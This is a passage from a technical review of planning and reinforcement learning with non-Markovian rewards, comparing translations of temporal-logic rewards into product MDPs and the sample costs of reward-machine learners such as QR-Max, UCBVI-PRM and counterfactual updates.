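The simplest translation, which Thiébaux and colleagues call PLTLSIM, takes a reward formula in past-time logic and records the truth value of every subformula. It needs almost no preparation, but it tracks "p one step ago" and "p two steps ago" even in the dead end. That produces three versions of the dead end and eight product states in total.

A planner can minimise this product in time polynomial in its size, using a variant of automaton minimisation, but it must first build the full product.

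PLTLMIN avoids this by computing in advance which formulas can still matter in each environment state. It uses regression, which turns a formula about the present into the condition that must have held one step earlier. For example, "q now, and p two steps ago" regresses to "p one step ago" if the agent arrives in a state where q is true, and to "false" if q is false there. PLTLMIN starts a list for each state with the reward formulas. It then takes each formula on the list of a possible next state, regresses it through that state, and adds the result to the current state's list. It repeats this until no list changes, then tracks only the formulas on each state's list. The dead end leads only to itself, and q is false there, so its list never grows beyond the reward formula and the state gets just one version.

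Bacchus and colleagues warn that computing these lists can take a number of rounds exponential in the size of the reward formulas, and that the lists can grow doubly exponentially. Thiébaux and colleagues give an exponential bound for both the rounds and the space. Bacchus and colleagues suggest starting with PLTLMIN's lists and falling back on all subformulas for any reward formula that causes trouble.

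PLTLMIN also has to go through the whole environment before planning starts, which defeats the purpose of a forward-search planner. Thiebaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002), in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, designed a translation for such planners, called FLTL. It uses formulas about the future with a special symbol, $, meaning "the agent receives the reward now". "Reward p the first time it holds" becomes

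¬p U (p ∧ $),

where U is a weak "until" that doesn't require p ever to happen.

FLTL rewrites the formula at each step, an operation called progression. It first assumes that no reward is due. If that makes the formula false, a reward must be due, so FLTL gives the reward and rewrites the formula again on that basis. In the example, the formula stays the same until p becomes true. Withholding the reward would then make the formula false, so the agent gets the reward and the formula becomes "true", which leaves nothing to track. A product state consists of the environment state and the remaining formula, and the planner creates it only when its search reaches it.

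The resulting product is blind minimal. In a truly minimal product, any two versions of the same environment state earn different rewards under some continuation that the environment allows, whereas in a blind-minimal product the environment may not allow any continuation that separates them. Blind minimality is close to applying the Myhill–Nerode test separately at each environment state. The reachable part of a product with the smallest automaton is also blind minimal, as long as every label occurs somewhere in the environment. In the dead-end example, FLTL gives seven states, one more than PLTLMIN.

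A blind-minimal product can be exponentially larger than a minimal one. Suppose the agent earns a reward if q holds exactly ten steps after p. If the environment never allows this, the reward needs no memory, but a blind-minimal product may still record whether p held at each of the last ten steps, in up to 1,024 combinations. A forward search can't rule out the reward without looking ten steps ahead.

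FLTL has two practical limits. Recognising that two remaining formulas are equivalent can require theorem proving, so the implementation uses fast simplification instead and may keep duplicates. The language also allows formulas that make no sense as rewards, such as "give a reward now if p will hold at the next step". The program stops with an error if such a formula leads to a contradiction, but the designer has to avoid writing it.

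### What the policy has to remember

An optimal policy can need less memory than the reward it maximises. In the dead-end example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to take b until q is true and then a until p is true. Taking a at once is faster when it works, but leads to the dead end with probability 0.16. This policy depends only on which propositions are true now. The reward depends on whether p was true two steps ago, so a planner needs that memory to calculate the values, but the agent can act without it.

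The difference is larger for the tour of ten sites. If moves never slip and the agent always starts in the same cell, an optimal policy follows one fixed route. The set of visited sites grows from none to ten, so the agent passes through at most 11 of the 1,024 automaton states. Finding the route is still hard, because it is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard even on a grid. So a small final policy doesn't imply that a planner could have found it in a small product. If moves can slip, the agent may land on sites earlier than planned, and the policy has to cover more sets of visited sites.

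*Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) describes a robot that earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, the trip may be so risky that the best policy is not to try, and the robot then doesn't need a record of when the order arrived. PLTLMIN has to keep that record because it constructs a product in which every policy, good or bad, earns the correct reward. Only a method that examines the history while searching for a policy can drop the record.

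### The cost of solving the product

Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, repeatedly updates an estimate of the value of every state. On the product, each update has the form

V(s, q) ← max over a of the sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) · [reward + γ V(s', q')],

where q' is the automaton state that follows q on the label of that step. If each action has at most k possible next environment states, one sweep over the product adds up at most |S||Q||A|k terms. The automaton makes this |Q| times as expensive as a sweep over the environment. It doesn't cost a factor of |Q|², because a deterministic automaton has only one next state for each outcome.

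In the grid, suppose a move can go as intended or slip to either side, so that k = 3. A sweep then takes 13,200 terms for ten sites in a fixed order and about 1.2 million for any order. With 20 sites in any order, it takes about 1.3 billion. The number of sweeps need not grow with the automaton, since each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps reduce that error by a factor of 1,000.

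If the automaton never returns to a state after leaving it, the planner can also work backwards. For "A, then B, then C", it can first solve the 100-cell problem of reaching C, then use those values to solve for reaching B, and then do the same for A. The unordered tour still requires solving 1,023 such problems, but each only once.

Without discounting, the error need not shrink at a fixed rate. Wells and colleagues point out that methods which approach the answer from below can't always settle a question such as whether some policy succeeds with probability at least 95%, because an estimate of 94% might still rise.

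All these requirements are polynomial in the size of the product, so the hardest cases come from translating the formula into an automaton. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that planning in an MDP for an LTL task is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in time doubly exponential in the input and is as hard as any problem that can. For a fixed formula, the time is only polynomial in the size of the environment. The agent's choices make the problem this hard. If the environment is a Markov chain, with probabilities but no actions, checking whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 takes only polynomial memory.

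The result is about worst-case formulas, and a better translation can't remove it. A designer can avoid it by using a more restricted language, such as past-time formulas, which need only singly exponential automata. The product and the time to solve it are then at most singly exponential.

### Adding variables instead of states

Many planning problems describe their environment by variables instead of a list of states. An environment with 20 true-or-false variables has 2^20 states, over a million, but a short description of how each action affects each variable may be enough to specify it. Listing every state of the product would lose this compactness. Bacchus and colleagues (1997) instead add the memory as further variables, a translation that Thiébaux and colleagues call PLTLSTR.

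Each new variable records whether a temporal subformula was true at the previous step. For "once A", the variable t means "the agent visited A before now", and its next value is "t or A". A more complex formula from the paper, "once (p since (q or previously r))", needs three variables:

- t1: the whole formula was true one step ago.
- t2: "p since (q or previously r)" was true one step ago.
- t3: r was true one step ago.

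The formula is true now exactly when q ∨ t3 ∨ (p ∧ t2) ∨ t1 is true. The number of added variables is at most the number of temporal operators, so the tour of ten sites needs ten variables instead of 1,024 automaton states.

The planner must also avoid listing states when it calculates values. It can use algebraic decision diagrams, which test one variable after another until they reach a number. These diagrams store identical parts only once and skip variables that don't affect the value. If the robot has no reason to deliver in bad weather, the part of the diagram for bad weather doesn't test when the order arrived. The planner SPUDD runs value iteration directly on such diagrams.

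PLTLSTR can't produce the smallest product in general, because it gives every environment state the same extra variables. In the dead-end example, it adds two variables, which gives 16 combinations, while PLTLMIN produces six states. The irrelevant combinations matter little if the diagrams ignore them, but diagrams save space only when many states have exactly the same value. In the tour, the value depends on the agent's position and on which sites remain, so most combinations must stay separate and the diagram can become about as large as a table.

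Bacchus and colleagues give a case where even the policy may have no short description. The agent earns a reward when q is true and p was true exactly n steps ago. One action makes q true at an unpredictable time within the next n steps. To decide when to take this action, the agent may need to know exactly when p was true, and the policy's decision tree may then grow exponentially with n.

Adding memory variables for past-time rewards leaves planning in the same worst-case complexity class. Michael Littman showed in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) that planning for MDPs described by variables is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it takes singly exponential time in the worst case. With n environment variables and m memory variables, the product has at most 2^(n+m) states, which is still singly exponential in the number of variables.

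Later work on planning uses the same construction for goals instead of rewards. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), by Luigi Bonassi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues, translates a past-time goal into an ordinary planning problem. The translation adds no actions, and the number of new variables is at most linear in the length of the goal. In the paper's tests, an existing planner generally did better with this translation than with earlier ones for LTLf goals. The same group extended the method to environments where actions have several possible outcomes. The benefit depends on having a short past-time formula, which tasks like the warehouse example don't have.

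### Which translation is fastest

Thiébaux and colleagues built NMRDPP, a planner that includes all these translations, and compared their running times on a computer with 500 MB of memory. The test problems had n true-or-false propositions. In the "on/off" environment, each action is an attempt to switch one proposition on or off. In the "complete" environment, any state can follow any other. Two more environments came from earlier tests of SPUDD, one chosen to be easy for it and one to be hard, and others were random.

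PLTLSIM was often ten times slower than PLTLMIN, even with minimisation afterwards, so the paper leaves it out of most comparisons. The type of reward affected the ranking of the methods more than the environment did. The table gives the results for the four hand-written environments with n up to 12. PLTLSTR(A) is a version of PLTLSTR that first computes which combinations of variables the agent can reach.

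| Reward | Growth over the environment | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time all propositions hold | constant factor | PLTLSTR(A) | PLTLMIN |
| Propositions hold one after another from the start | proportional to n | FLTL | PLTLSTR |
| One proposition held at the last step and the next one holds now | polynomial in n | PLTLSTR | FLTL |
| All propositions held n steps ago | proportional to 2^n | PLTLSTR | PLTLMIN |

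(The polynomial in the third row is a loose bound. That reward depends only on the current and previous states, so one extra bit is enough.)

The size of the smallest product doesn't predict which method is fastest. PLTLSTR was usually the fastest until it ran out of memory, which happened in the last row for larger n. It was slowest on the long sequence, because splitting the formula into subformulas loses the order of the events, and the planner has to recompute it. FLTL keeps the order because it removes one event at a time from the formula. Wording also affected speed, as "n steps ago, all propositions held" ran faster than the equivalent "the first held n steps ago, and the second held n steps ago, and so on", which has n times as many temporal subformulas.

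Other tests used rewards for reaching a goal n steps after a trigger. When the goal was impossible, PLTLMIN and PLTLSTR did well, while FLTL kept tracking triggers needlessly. When the trigger was impossible, FLTL had nothing to track and was far faster. When the goal or trigger was possible but not worth pursuing, PLTLSTR could still ignore the goal and FLTL could still ignore the trigger, but PLTLMIN could ignore neither.

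The experiments also contradicted the claim by Bacchus and colleagues that PLTLMIN always produces the smallest product. It can fail to do so when there are several reward formulas, because it records which of them are true even if only the total reward matters. Suppose each proposition that was true at the previous step earns the same amount. In the on/off environment, at most one proposition changes per step, so a state has up to n + 1 possible predecessors, and PLTLMIN keeps a separate version of the state for each. Three versions are enough, because the predecessor can only have one fewer true proposition, the same number or one more. The measured sizes match these figures. Relative to the environment, the product was at most three times as large with FLTL and grew in proportion to n with PLTLMIN.

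*Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gretton, Price and Thiébaux, 2003) reports the same flaw. A designer can work around it by writing a separate formula for each possible total, but these formulas are exponentially long. Merging equivalent states after PLTLMIN finishes would also fix it, but the planner would already have built the larger product.

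A more realistic test involved an elevator serving n passengers on n floors, with a reward of 50 the first time each passenger reached their destination. PLTLSTR(A) was fastest for small n but soon ran out of memory as n grew, and FLTL eventually became the fastest. PLTLMIN's product was no smaller than PLTLSIM's, because both distinguished states by which passenger had just arrived. A harder version added rewards for non-stop travel, travelling in one direction only and keeping certain passengers supervised. FLTL was again the fastest, but its product was only slightly smaller than PLTLMIN's, so most of its speed advantage came from avoiding the preparation.

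Each point in the elevator results comes from a single random problem, and the memory limits reflect computers of that time, so the exact crossover points don't mean much. The problems were also small. A planner for the classical version of the harder task, which has fixed goals instead of rewards, had already found optimal plans for 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much slower machine.

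Knowledge about good plans could make a much larger difference than the choice of translation. NMRDPP lets the designer add a formula that every sensible plan satisfies, such as "p is always followed by q". The planner rewrites this formula along with the reward and abandons any path that violates the formula. This adds a third component to each product state but can remove far more states than it creates. NMRDPP entered a planning competition with and without such formulas. The competition used ordinary Markovian rewards, so it tested only the pruning. In six goal-based problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, the version with the formulas reached the goal in every run, while the version without them couldn't attempt any of the six.

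## How many samples learning on the product takes

A learner has to estimate transition probabilities by acting, and on a product it can easily estimate the same ones many times. The results below assume that the agent observes the automaton state q at every step. They cover discounted, episodic or average reward, because LTL tasks over infinite traces have no general PAC guarantee.

### Learning the same move 1,024 times

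R-Max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2003, is one of the simplest learners with a PAC guarantee. It counts how often the agent has tried each state-action pair. After m tries, it treats the pair as known and uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. Until then, it assumes that the pair leads to the highest possible return. The agent plans in this optimistic model and follows the plan. The plan is either close to optimal or likely to lead to an unknown pair, where the agent gathers data.

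The product has |S||Q||A| state-action pairs, so R-Max may need |S||Q||A|m visits before it has marked them all as known. For ten sites in any order on the 10 × 10 grid, with m = 39, that is 100 × 1,024 × 4 × 39, or about 16.0 million visits.

Nearly all of this sampling is repetition. Suppose that a move north from some cell slips to the east one time in ten. The chance of slipping doesn't depend on which sites the agent has visited, but R-Max needs 39 tries with no site visited, another 39 with only A visited, and so on for each of the 1,024 sets of visited sites, which can add up to 39,936 tries of a single move. Any structure-oblivious learner wastes data the same way, because nothing it learns about (s, q) changes its estimates for (s, q̂).

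### Separate counts for the environment and the automaton

The environment factor in the product's transition rule, P(s' | s, a), doesn't contain q, so a learner can pool every try of action a in s, whatever the automaton state was. QR-Max, a version of R-Max by Trapasso and colleagues, does this. It keeps one counter for each pair (s, a) and another for each pair (q, s') of an automaton state and the environment state that the automaton reads next. A pair (s, a) becomes known after m_E visits and a pair (q, s') after m_Q visits. The planner combines both estimates, so an environment transition learned in q0 is also available in automaton states the agent has never reached.

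The number of visits needed to learn everything falls from |S||Q||A|m to

|S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q.

For a deterministic automaton, one observation is enough, so m_Q = 1. In the grid with m_E = 39, learning the environment takes 400 × 39 = 15,600 visits and learning the automaton takes 102,400, for a total of 118,000, about 135 times fewer than for R-Max. For ten sites in a fixed order, the total is 16,700 with sharing and 171,600 for R-Max, so sharing reduces the total by a factor of about ten.

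Most of the 118,000 visits go into learning the automaton. QR-Max observes q but doesn't know how it changes, so it has to see every combination of automaton state and cell. An agent that already has the automaton needs only the 15,600 visits, however many automaton states there are. An agent that observes labels can also avoid most of the visits beyond those 15,600, because all cells without a site have the same effect on the automaton. It would have to learn at most 10,240 combinations (1,024 automaton states × 10 sites).

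The saving is much smaller if the automaton is random and the agent doesn't know its probabilities. If m_Q also has to be 39, the count for QR-Max is about 4.0 million, only four times lower than for R-Max, because the only saving in the larger term is that samples aren't repeated for each of the four actions. Counting by label instead of by cell would reduce the QR-Max count to about 415,000.

These counts include only useful visits, but the agent also spends steps travelling to places it doesn't know. Trapasso and colleagues bound the number of these steps with the standard argument for R-Max. Let U be the total number of visits needed, and let H be the number of steps after which discounting makes later rewards negligible. If the current policy is more than ε worse than optimal, it must have at least some probability p of reaching an unknown place within H steps, since otherwise the model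 would be accurate wherever the policy goes. Each such arrival counts as one of the U visits, so the number of steps with a poor policy is at most of order (HU/p) log(U/δ). With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, H is 53 and p is 0.005, so the bound is more than 10,000 times U.

The threshold of 39, which Trapasso and colleagues chose by experiment, is also far below what their proof requires. With the same values and δ = 0.05, the formulas in the proof require more than 20 million visits to each state-action pair of the grid. The comparison between 16.0 million and 118,000 shows how the two methods scale, but neither number comes with a guarantee.

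### Regret with a known reward machine

Regret bounds usually grow with the square root of the number of state-action pairs to learn. After i tries of an action, the error in its estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/√i, and the agent may lose reward in proportion to that error each time it uses the estimate. Over N tries, the losses add up to about 2√N. If T steps are spread evenly over X state-action pairs, which is the worst case, the total loss is X · 2√(T/X) = 2√(XT). A structure-oblivious learner has X = |S||Q||A|, while one that pools its data has X = |S||A|. Pooling should therefore reduce regret by a factor of √|Q|, and the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss by a factor of |Q|.

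Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, prove a bound of this form for tasks with episodes of H steps. Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, knows the reward machine, including its probabilities if it is random, but has to learn the environment. Its regret after T steps in total is at most of order

√(H|S||A|T) + H²|S|²|A|^(3/2) + H√T,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of automaton states appears only inside a logarithm.

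UCBVI-PRM adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, with a larger bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. UCBVI, the algorithm it builds on, bases the bonus on uncertainty about the next product state. Lin and Zhang first average over the machine's known transitions, which gives a value W(q, s, a, s') for reaching environment state s'. Only s' is then uncertain, and every earlier try of a in s is evidence about it. This saves samples but not computation, since the algorithm still calculates a value for every combination of s and q when it plans.

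The first term dominates only in very long runs. Lin and Zhang require T ≥ H³|S|³|A|² and |S||A| ≥ H. For the tour of ten sites with episodes of 100 steps, the first condition means at least 1.6 × 10^13 steps. The second term has a constant of 2,500, so it is 2 × 10^12 before logarithms. A learner in this task can lose at most one unit of reward per episode, so the bound exceeds the largest possible regret in any run shorter than 2 × 10^14 steps. The bound describes how regret eventually grows, and estimating regret in a run of practical length requires other evidence.

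### Data that serves any reward

An agent can also learn the environment's transitions before it is given a task, because they don't depend on the task. In a second algorithm by Lin and Zhang, the agent first learns, for each environment state, a policy that visits that state as often as possible. It then follows randomly chosen policies from this set and records the transitions it observes. Afterwards, it can use the estimated transitions to plan for any history-dependent reward without further experience.

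The number of episodes is of order |S|^5|A|³H²G²/ε² for small ε, where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. It doesn't depend on |Q|, and the agent doesn't need to know the automaton while it explores. But |S|^5 is 10^10 for the 100 cells of the grid. With earlier algorithms for ordinary Markovian rewards, the number of episodes grows only as |S|².

Part of the difference comes from the proof. A history-dependent reward can depend on a single transition early in the episode, so an error in that transition's probability can affect the whole return G. The proof therefore has to control the error for each triple (s, a, s') separately, whereas with Markovian rewards, errors for different next states can partly cancel. The result assumes that the agent has a planner for the reward it eventually receives. For a reward machine, this can be value iteration on the product, which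 takes its usual amount of computation.

### Average reward with an unknown machine

Bourel and colleagues study agents that act forever and try to maximise their average reward per step. The agent observes the state of the reward machine but doesn't know its transition probabilities. In this setting, the bounds depend on the diameter D of the product. D is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one product state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is finite only if every product state can be reached from every other, so a tour of the sites has to start over after each round.

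The UCRL-PRM algorithm keeps a range of plausible values around each estimated probability. It finds the model within these ranges that allows the highest average reward, and follows that model's best policy until the number of visits to some pair (s, a), or to some combination of an automaton state and a label, has doubled. UCRL2, an earlier algorithm that ignores the product's structure, does the same with a single set of ranges for the whole product.

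With two sets of ranges, finding the best model requires maximising over products of two unknown probabilities, one from the environment and one from the machine, which is NP-hard in general. Bourel and colleagues instead allow every model whose product probabilities differ from the estimates by at most the sum of the two errors. This set is slightly too large, but a linear program can search it efficiently.

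Since the errors add instead of multiplying, so do the terms in the regret bound. For the tighter of two versions, UCRL-PRM-B, the leading terms are

D√(|S||A|K T) + D√(|Q|E K' T),

where E is the largest number of labels that matter in any automaton state, and K and K' are the numbers of possible next states of the environment and the automaton. The corresponding bound for a structure-oblivious learner is D√(|S||Q||A|K'' T), where K'' counts the possible next product states.

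For the repeating tour of ten sites, with three possible outcomes per move, the oblivious bound is about 1,108 D√T and the bound for UCRL-PRM-B about 136 D√T. Three quarters of the latter come from learning the machine. With a machine that is deterministic, Bourel and colleagues drop the ranges for the automaton, which leaves about 35 D√T, or 32 times less than the oblivious bound. That factor is √|Q|, as the rough calculation above suggests. (UCRL-PRM-B has one more term, which contains |Q|²|S|² but grows only logarithmically with T. Like the extra term for UCBVI-PRM, it makes the bound uninformative for short runs.)

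### Whether |Q| really disappears

Both regret bounds still depend on how long the task takes, measured by either the horizon H or the diameter D. Tasks with larger automata often take longer. For example, if the agent has to visit several sites in a fixed order, each additional site adds an automaton state and another trip across the grid, so H and D grow in proportion to |Q|. The regret bound for UCBVI-PRM then grows with √|Q|.

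A lower bound by Bourel and colleagues shows that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. They construct tasks with deterministic reward machines in which every learner's expected regret is at least of order

√(D|S||A|T),

even if it knows the machine and its rewards. The construction requires D to be at least |Q|(6 + 2 log|S|), with the logarithm taken to base |A|. For the smallest diameter that the theorem allows, the lower bound is therefore at least of order √(|Q||S||A|T). The number of automaton states has come back through the diameter.

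Sharing still improves the upper bound on such tasks. When D is proportional to |Q|, the bound with sharing is proportional to |Q| and the oblivious one to |Q|^1.5, so sharing still lowers the bound by a factor of √|Q|. However, the bound with sharing is "independent of |Q|" only when comparing tasks of the same duration.

The ten-site tour in any order is a more favourable case. Its automaton has over 1,000 states, but the agent can get from any combination of cell and visited set to any other by finishing the current round and starting the next, which takes a few hundred steps at most if moves rarely slip. The lower bound requires a diameter of about 13,000 steps, so it doesn't apply. D grows roughly with the number of sites n, while |Q| grows with 2^n. Sharing therefore removes most of the exponential growth in the number of samples if the agent knows the automaton, but planning time still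 grows exponentially.

### Why the full diameter is often too pessimistic

The regret bounds depend on the diameter D because an error about where an action leads can send the agent to the wrong part of the product. The agent then loses at most the reward it misses while travelling back, which can take D steps in an arbitrary MDP. But in a product, one step can move the automaton only to the states that follow q on the labels available in s.

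Bourel and colleagues use this to define an RM-restricted diameter for each product state (s, q), which is the longest expected travel time between any two product states whose automaton states can come directly after q when the environment is in s. In their example, the automaton's states form a ring and the environment has two states, s0 and s1. No event can happen in s0. In s1, one action moves the automaton clockwise and the other moves it anticlockwise. If each step in s0 has a 0.1 probability of leading to s1, getting there takes ten steps on average.

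With 100 automaton states, the far side of the ring is 50 moves away, and the diameter is about 501 steps. But a single step from s1 can only lead to the two neighbours of q, and the longest path between those takes about 21 steps, which is the restricted diameter. With 1,000 automaton states, the diameter would be about 5,001 steps, and the restricted diameter would still be about 21.

The bound for UCRL-RM-B, the version of the algorithm for deterministic reward machines, replaces D with the restricted diameters in the term that sums over states and actions. Bourel and colleagues conclude that it can improve on the structure-oblivious bound by up to |Q|^1.5, which would be a factor of 1,000 for this ring. However, their theorem also has a D√T term, which uses the full diameter. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two terms for the ring are about 45√T and 501√T, against about 12,300√T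 for the oblivious learner, so the improvement is a factor of about 22. To get close to |Q|^1.5, the environment would have to be large enough for the first term to dominate, with well over |Q|² possible transitions (s, a, s') instead of the six in this example.

### Must an oblivious learner pay for |Q|?

Lin and Zhang state that an off-the-shelf algorithm on the product can't have a regret bound better than √(H|Q||S||A|T). They rely on a theorem by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner that for every learner there is an MDP of a given size on which its regret grows with the square root of the number of states. The product has |S||Q| states, which would give the extra factor of √|Q|.

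Bourel and colleagues point out that this step doesn't work. The theorem shows that a general-purpose algorithm does badly on some MDP with |S||Q| states, but that MDP may not be a product. The hard MDPs in the theorem hide a slightly better action in a way that no product with a reward machine can reproduce, because in a product an action has the same effect on the environment in every automaton state.

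The claim is still plausible for learners that keep their data separate. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses one of |A| levers, one of which wins slightly more often than the others. An automaton cycles through |Q| positions, and the prize for a win differs slightly at each. The same lever is best everywhere, so an agent that pools its data faces a single problem with regret of order √(|A|T). A learner that treats the positions as unrelated faces |Q| separate problems with T/|Q| tries each. By the standard lower bound for such problems, its regret is at least of order |Q| · √(|A|T/|Q|) = √(|Q||A|T) for some choice of the best lever. Obliviousness therefore increases regret by a factor of √|Q| on some products. On others the increase may be smaller, for example because the agent rarely visits most automaton states.

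### Counterfactual updates

UCBVI-PRM, UCRL-PRM and QR-Max all store estimated transition probabilities, whereas Q-learning stores only an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning has no counts to pool, but it can use one environment transition for many updates.

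Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Suppose the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s'. For every automaton state q̂, CRM uses the reward machine to compute which automaton state would have come next and what reward the agent would have received, then uses both to update the value of a in (s, q̂). The same group's earlier method, QRM, applies the same idea with a separate set of values for each automaton state.

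In the task "A, then B, then C", suppose that an agent which has visited nothing steps onto C. The real experience is worthless, since the automaton stays in q0 and there is no reward. CRM also makes these updates:

- From q1, the automaton would have stayed in q1, with no reward.
- From q2, it would have moved to q3, with a reward of 1.
- From q3, it would have stayed in q3, with no reward.

The agent has now learned that stepping onto C pays off after A and B, although it has never been to either.

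These updates are valid because the reward machine doesn't alter the dynamics of the environment, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes in deriving the method. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to show that the classic convergence proof for Q-learning also covers CRM, so CRM finds an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action. The proof doesn't bound the number of steps this takes, and CRM has no PAC guarantee comparable to QR-Max's.

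CRM works with any off-policy method, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen. With a neural network, the agent adds the counterfactual experiences to the replay buffer, the store of past transitions the network learns from. CRM requires a known reward machine, whereas QR-Max only requires q to be observable. CRM also makes |Q| updates per step, which would be 1,024 for the tour of ten sites.

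CRM's 1,024 counterfactual experiences all reuse the outcome of one real step, so if the agent slips in that step, it slips in all of them. CRM applies that outcome to every automaton state but adds no new information about the environment. The 1,024 experiences therefore can't replace 1,024 real ones when estimating how often a move slips.

The review *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023) reports that CRM did better than the alternatives in most of Toro Icarte and colleagues' test environments. Some of the tests used deep networks and continuous actions, to which the tabular convergence proof doesn't apply.

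### Measured savings in gridworlds

Trapasso and colleagues compared QR-Max with other learners on variants of the office task, in which the agent carries coffee and mail around a grid. Moves went wrong 20% of the time. The table gives the number of training steps, averaged over ten runs, until the learned policy was as good as the value-iteration policy according to a statistical test. QR-MaxRM is a version of QR-Max that knows the reward machine and adds counterfactual updates. UCBVI and R-Max ran on the product without sharing, and the UCBVI figures are for the best of three variants.

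| Method | Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 | Seven locations, 12 × 9 | Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-MaxRM | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QR-Max | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| R-Max | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| UCBVI | 142,015 | 250,800 | 80,160 |
| QRM | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |

Comparing QR-Max with R-Max best isolates the effect of sharing, because both use a threshold of 39 and neither knows the machine. Sharing reduced the number of steps by factors of 3.4, 11 and 4. On the 10 × 10 grid, QR-Max took 14,483 steps, close to the 15,600 needed to try each of the 400 state-action pairs 39 times.

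QRM did far worse than the other methods on the third map for a different reason. A nearby coffee machine gave a reward of 1, and a more distant one gave a reward of 1,000. QRM explored by choosing a random action 10% of the time and kept returning to the nearer machine. Counterfactual updates help an agent learn from what it has seen, but they don't lead it to new states.

A second set of experiments used five tasks on each of three maps, with results averaged over 30 runs. These are the results for three of the tasks on the largest map (15 × 15 cells). The automaton sizes follow from the task descriptions and leave out failure by breaking a decoration. R-MaxRM is R-Max with counterfactual updates.

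| Method | Coffee to the office (3 automaton states) | Coffee and mail in any order (5) | Seven locations (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 501,559 | 1,105,417 | 5,471,046 |
| QRM | 297,975 | 406,122 | 891,160 |
| R-Max | 201,731 | 388,562 | 1,581,301 |
| R-MaxRM | 73,832 | 111,349 | 128,950 |
| QR-Max | 98,663 | 110,808 | 159,597 |
| QR-MaxRM | 33,815 | 21,856 | 14,717 |

As the automaton grew from three states to nine, the number of steps rose about elevenfold for Q-learning and eightfold for R-Max, the two methods that share no experience between automaton states. It rose threefold for QRM and less than twofold for QR-Max and R-MaxRM. These last two took similar numbers of steps throughout, which makes sense because R-MaxRM's counterfactual updates for every automaton state give it the same pooled data that QR-Max gets from its separate counters.

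The results for QR-MaxRM need more caution because it took fewer steps on harder tasks, although the map was the same and the agent had just as much to learn about it. On all three maps, QR-Max took about 3 times as many steps as QR-MaxRM for the automata with three states, 5 times as many for those with five, and 9 to 11 times as many for the one with nine. This suggests that QR-MaxRM counts each real step once per automaton state. A pair would then reach the threshold of 39 after about 13 real tries with three automaton states, and after four or five with nine. If so, much of the apparent gain comes from requiring fewer real tries of each pair. Lowering the threshold should speed up QR-Max in the same way, since Trapasso and colleagues report that its training time is roughly proportional to the threshold. The resulting policies still passed the test on these small maps, but that may only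 mean that 39 tries were more than necessary.

The paper also reports two different figures for QR-MaxRM with seven locations on the largest map, 14,717 steps in one place and 5,806 in another. The figures for QR-Max, R-Max and QRM are the same in both places.

The stopping rule for the first set of experiments has weaknesses too. At regular intervals, the learned policy and the value-iteration policy each ran for 10,000 episodes, and training ended once a Welch t-test found no significant difference at the 10% level. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two policies are equally good, and repeated testing gives a slightly worse policy several chances to pass. The test is also not very sensitive to success in long tasks. An optimal run through the seven locations on the 12 × 9 map takes 78 steps on average, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 after 78 steps is worth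 less than 0.0003. The penalty for hitting a decoration is 100, so a few accidents can hide any difference in how often the policies finish.

None of this casts much doubt on the main comparison between R-Max and QR-Max, where the gap is large and grows with the size of the automaton, as the theory predicts. But the largest environment had 225 cells and the largest automaton about nine states, so learning how q changes adds almost no visits. The experiments don't include a task like the ten-site tour, where learning how q changes would take most of the visits.

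In the five configurations where the paper measured both algorithms, the best UCBVI variant took about 4 to 14 times as many steps as QR-Max. These measurements give a more realistic idea of the gains than the paper's theoretical estimate that QR-Max needs a billion times fewer samples than UCBVI on a 15 × 15 grid. That estimate omits the thresholds and the discount factor from QR-Max's count, and it miscalculates 225 × 4 × 250³ as 3.5 × 10^12 instead of 1.4 × 10^10.

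Lin and Zhang tested UCBVI-PRM on two small problems, with 16 runs each. In RiverSwim, an agent swims along a chain of states against a current and earns a reward for visiting both ends in sequence. UCBVI-PRM had little advantage over the algorithms of Bourel and colleagues with 5 states and episodes of 10 steps, but its advantage grew with 10 and 15 states and longer episodes. In the other problem, a warehouse robot fetches an item that isn't ready 20% of the time and delivers it to a location that is occupied 10% of the time. UCBVI-PRM had lower regret than ordinary UCBVI on the product in warehouses of 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 cells, and the gap widened with size. Both experiments varied the environment and the horizon but kept the same small machine, so they don't show how regret changes with |Q|.

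### Continuous environments

Counting visits requires a finite number of environment states. When the states are continuous, Trapasso and colleagues group them into buckets with SimHash, which assigns similar vectors to the same bucket with high probability. They then run QR-Max on the buckets and keep the automaton state exact. With |B| buckets, the number of quantities to learn grows with |B||A| + |B||Q| instead of |B||Q||A|. On continuous versions of Frozen Lake and the office task, this method came close to optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a standard deep Q-network needed more than 500.

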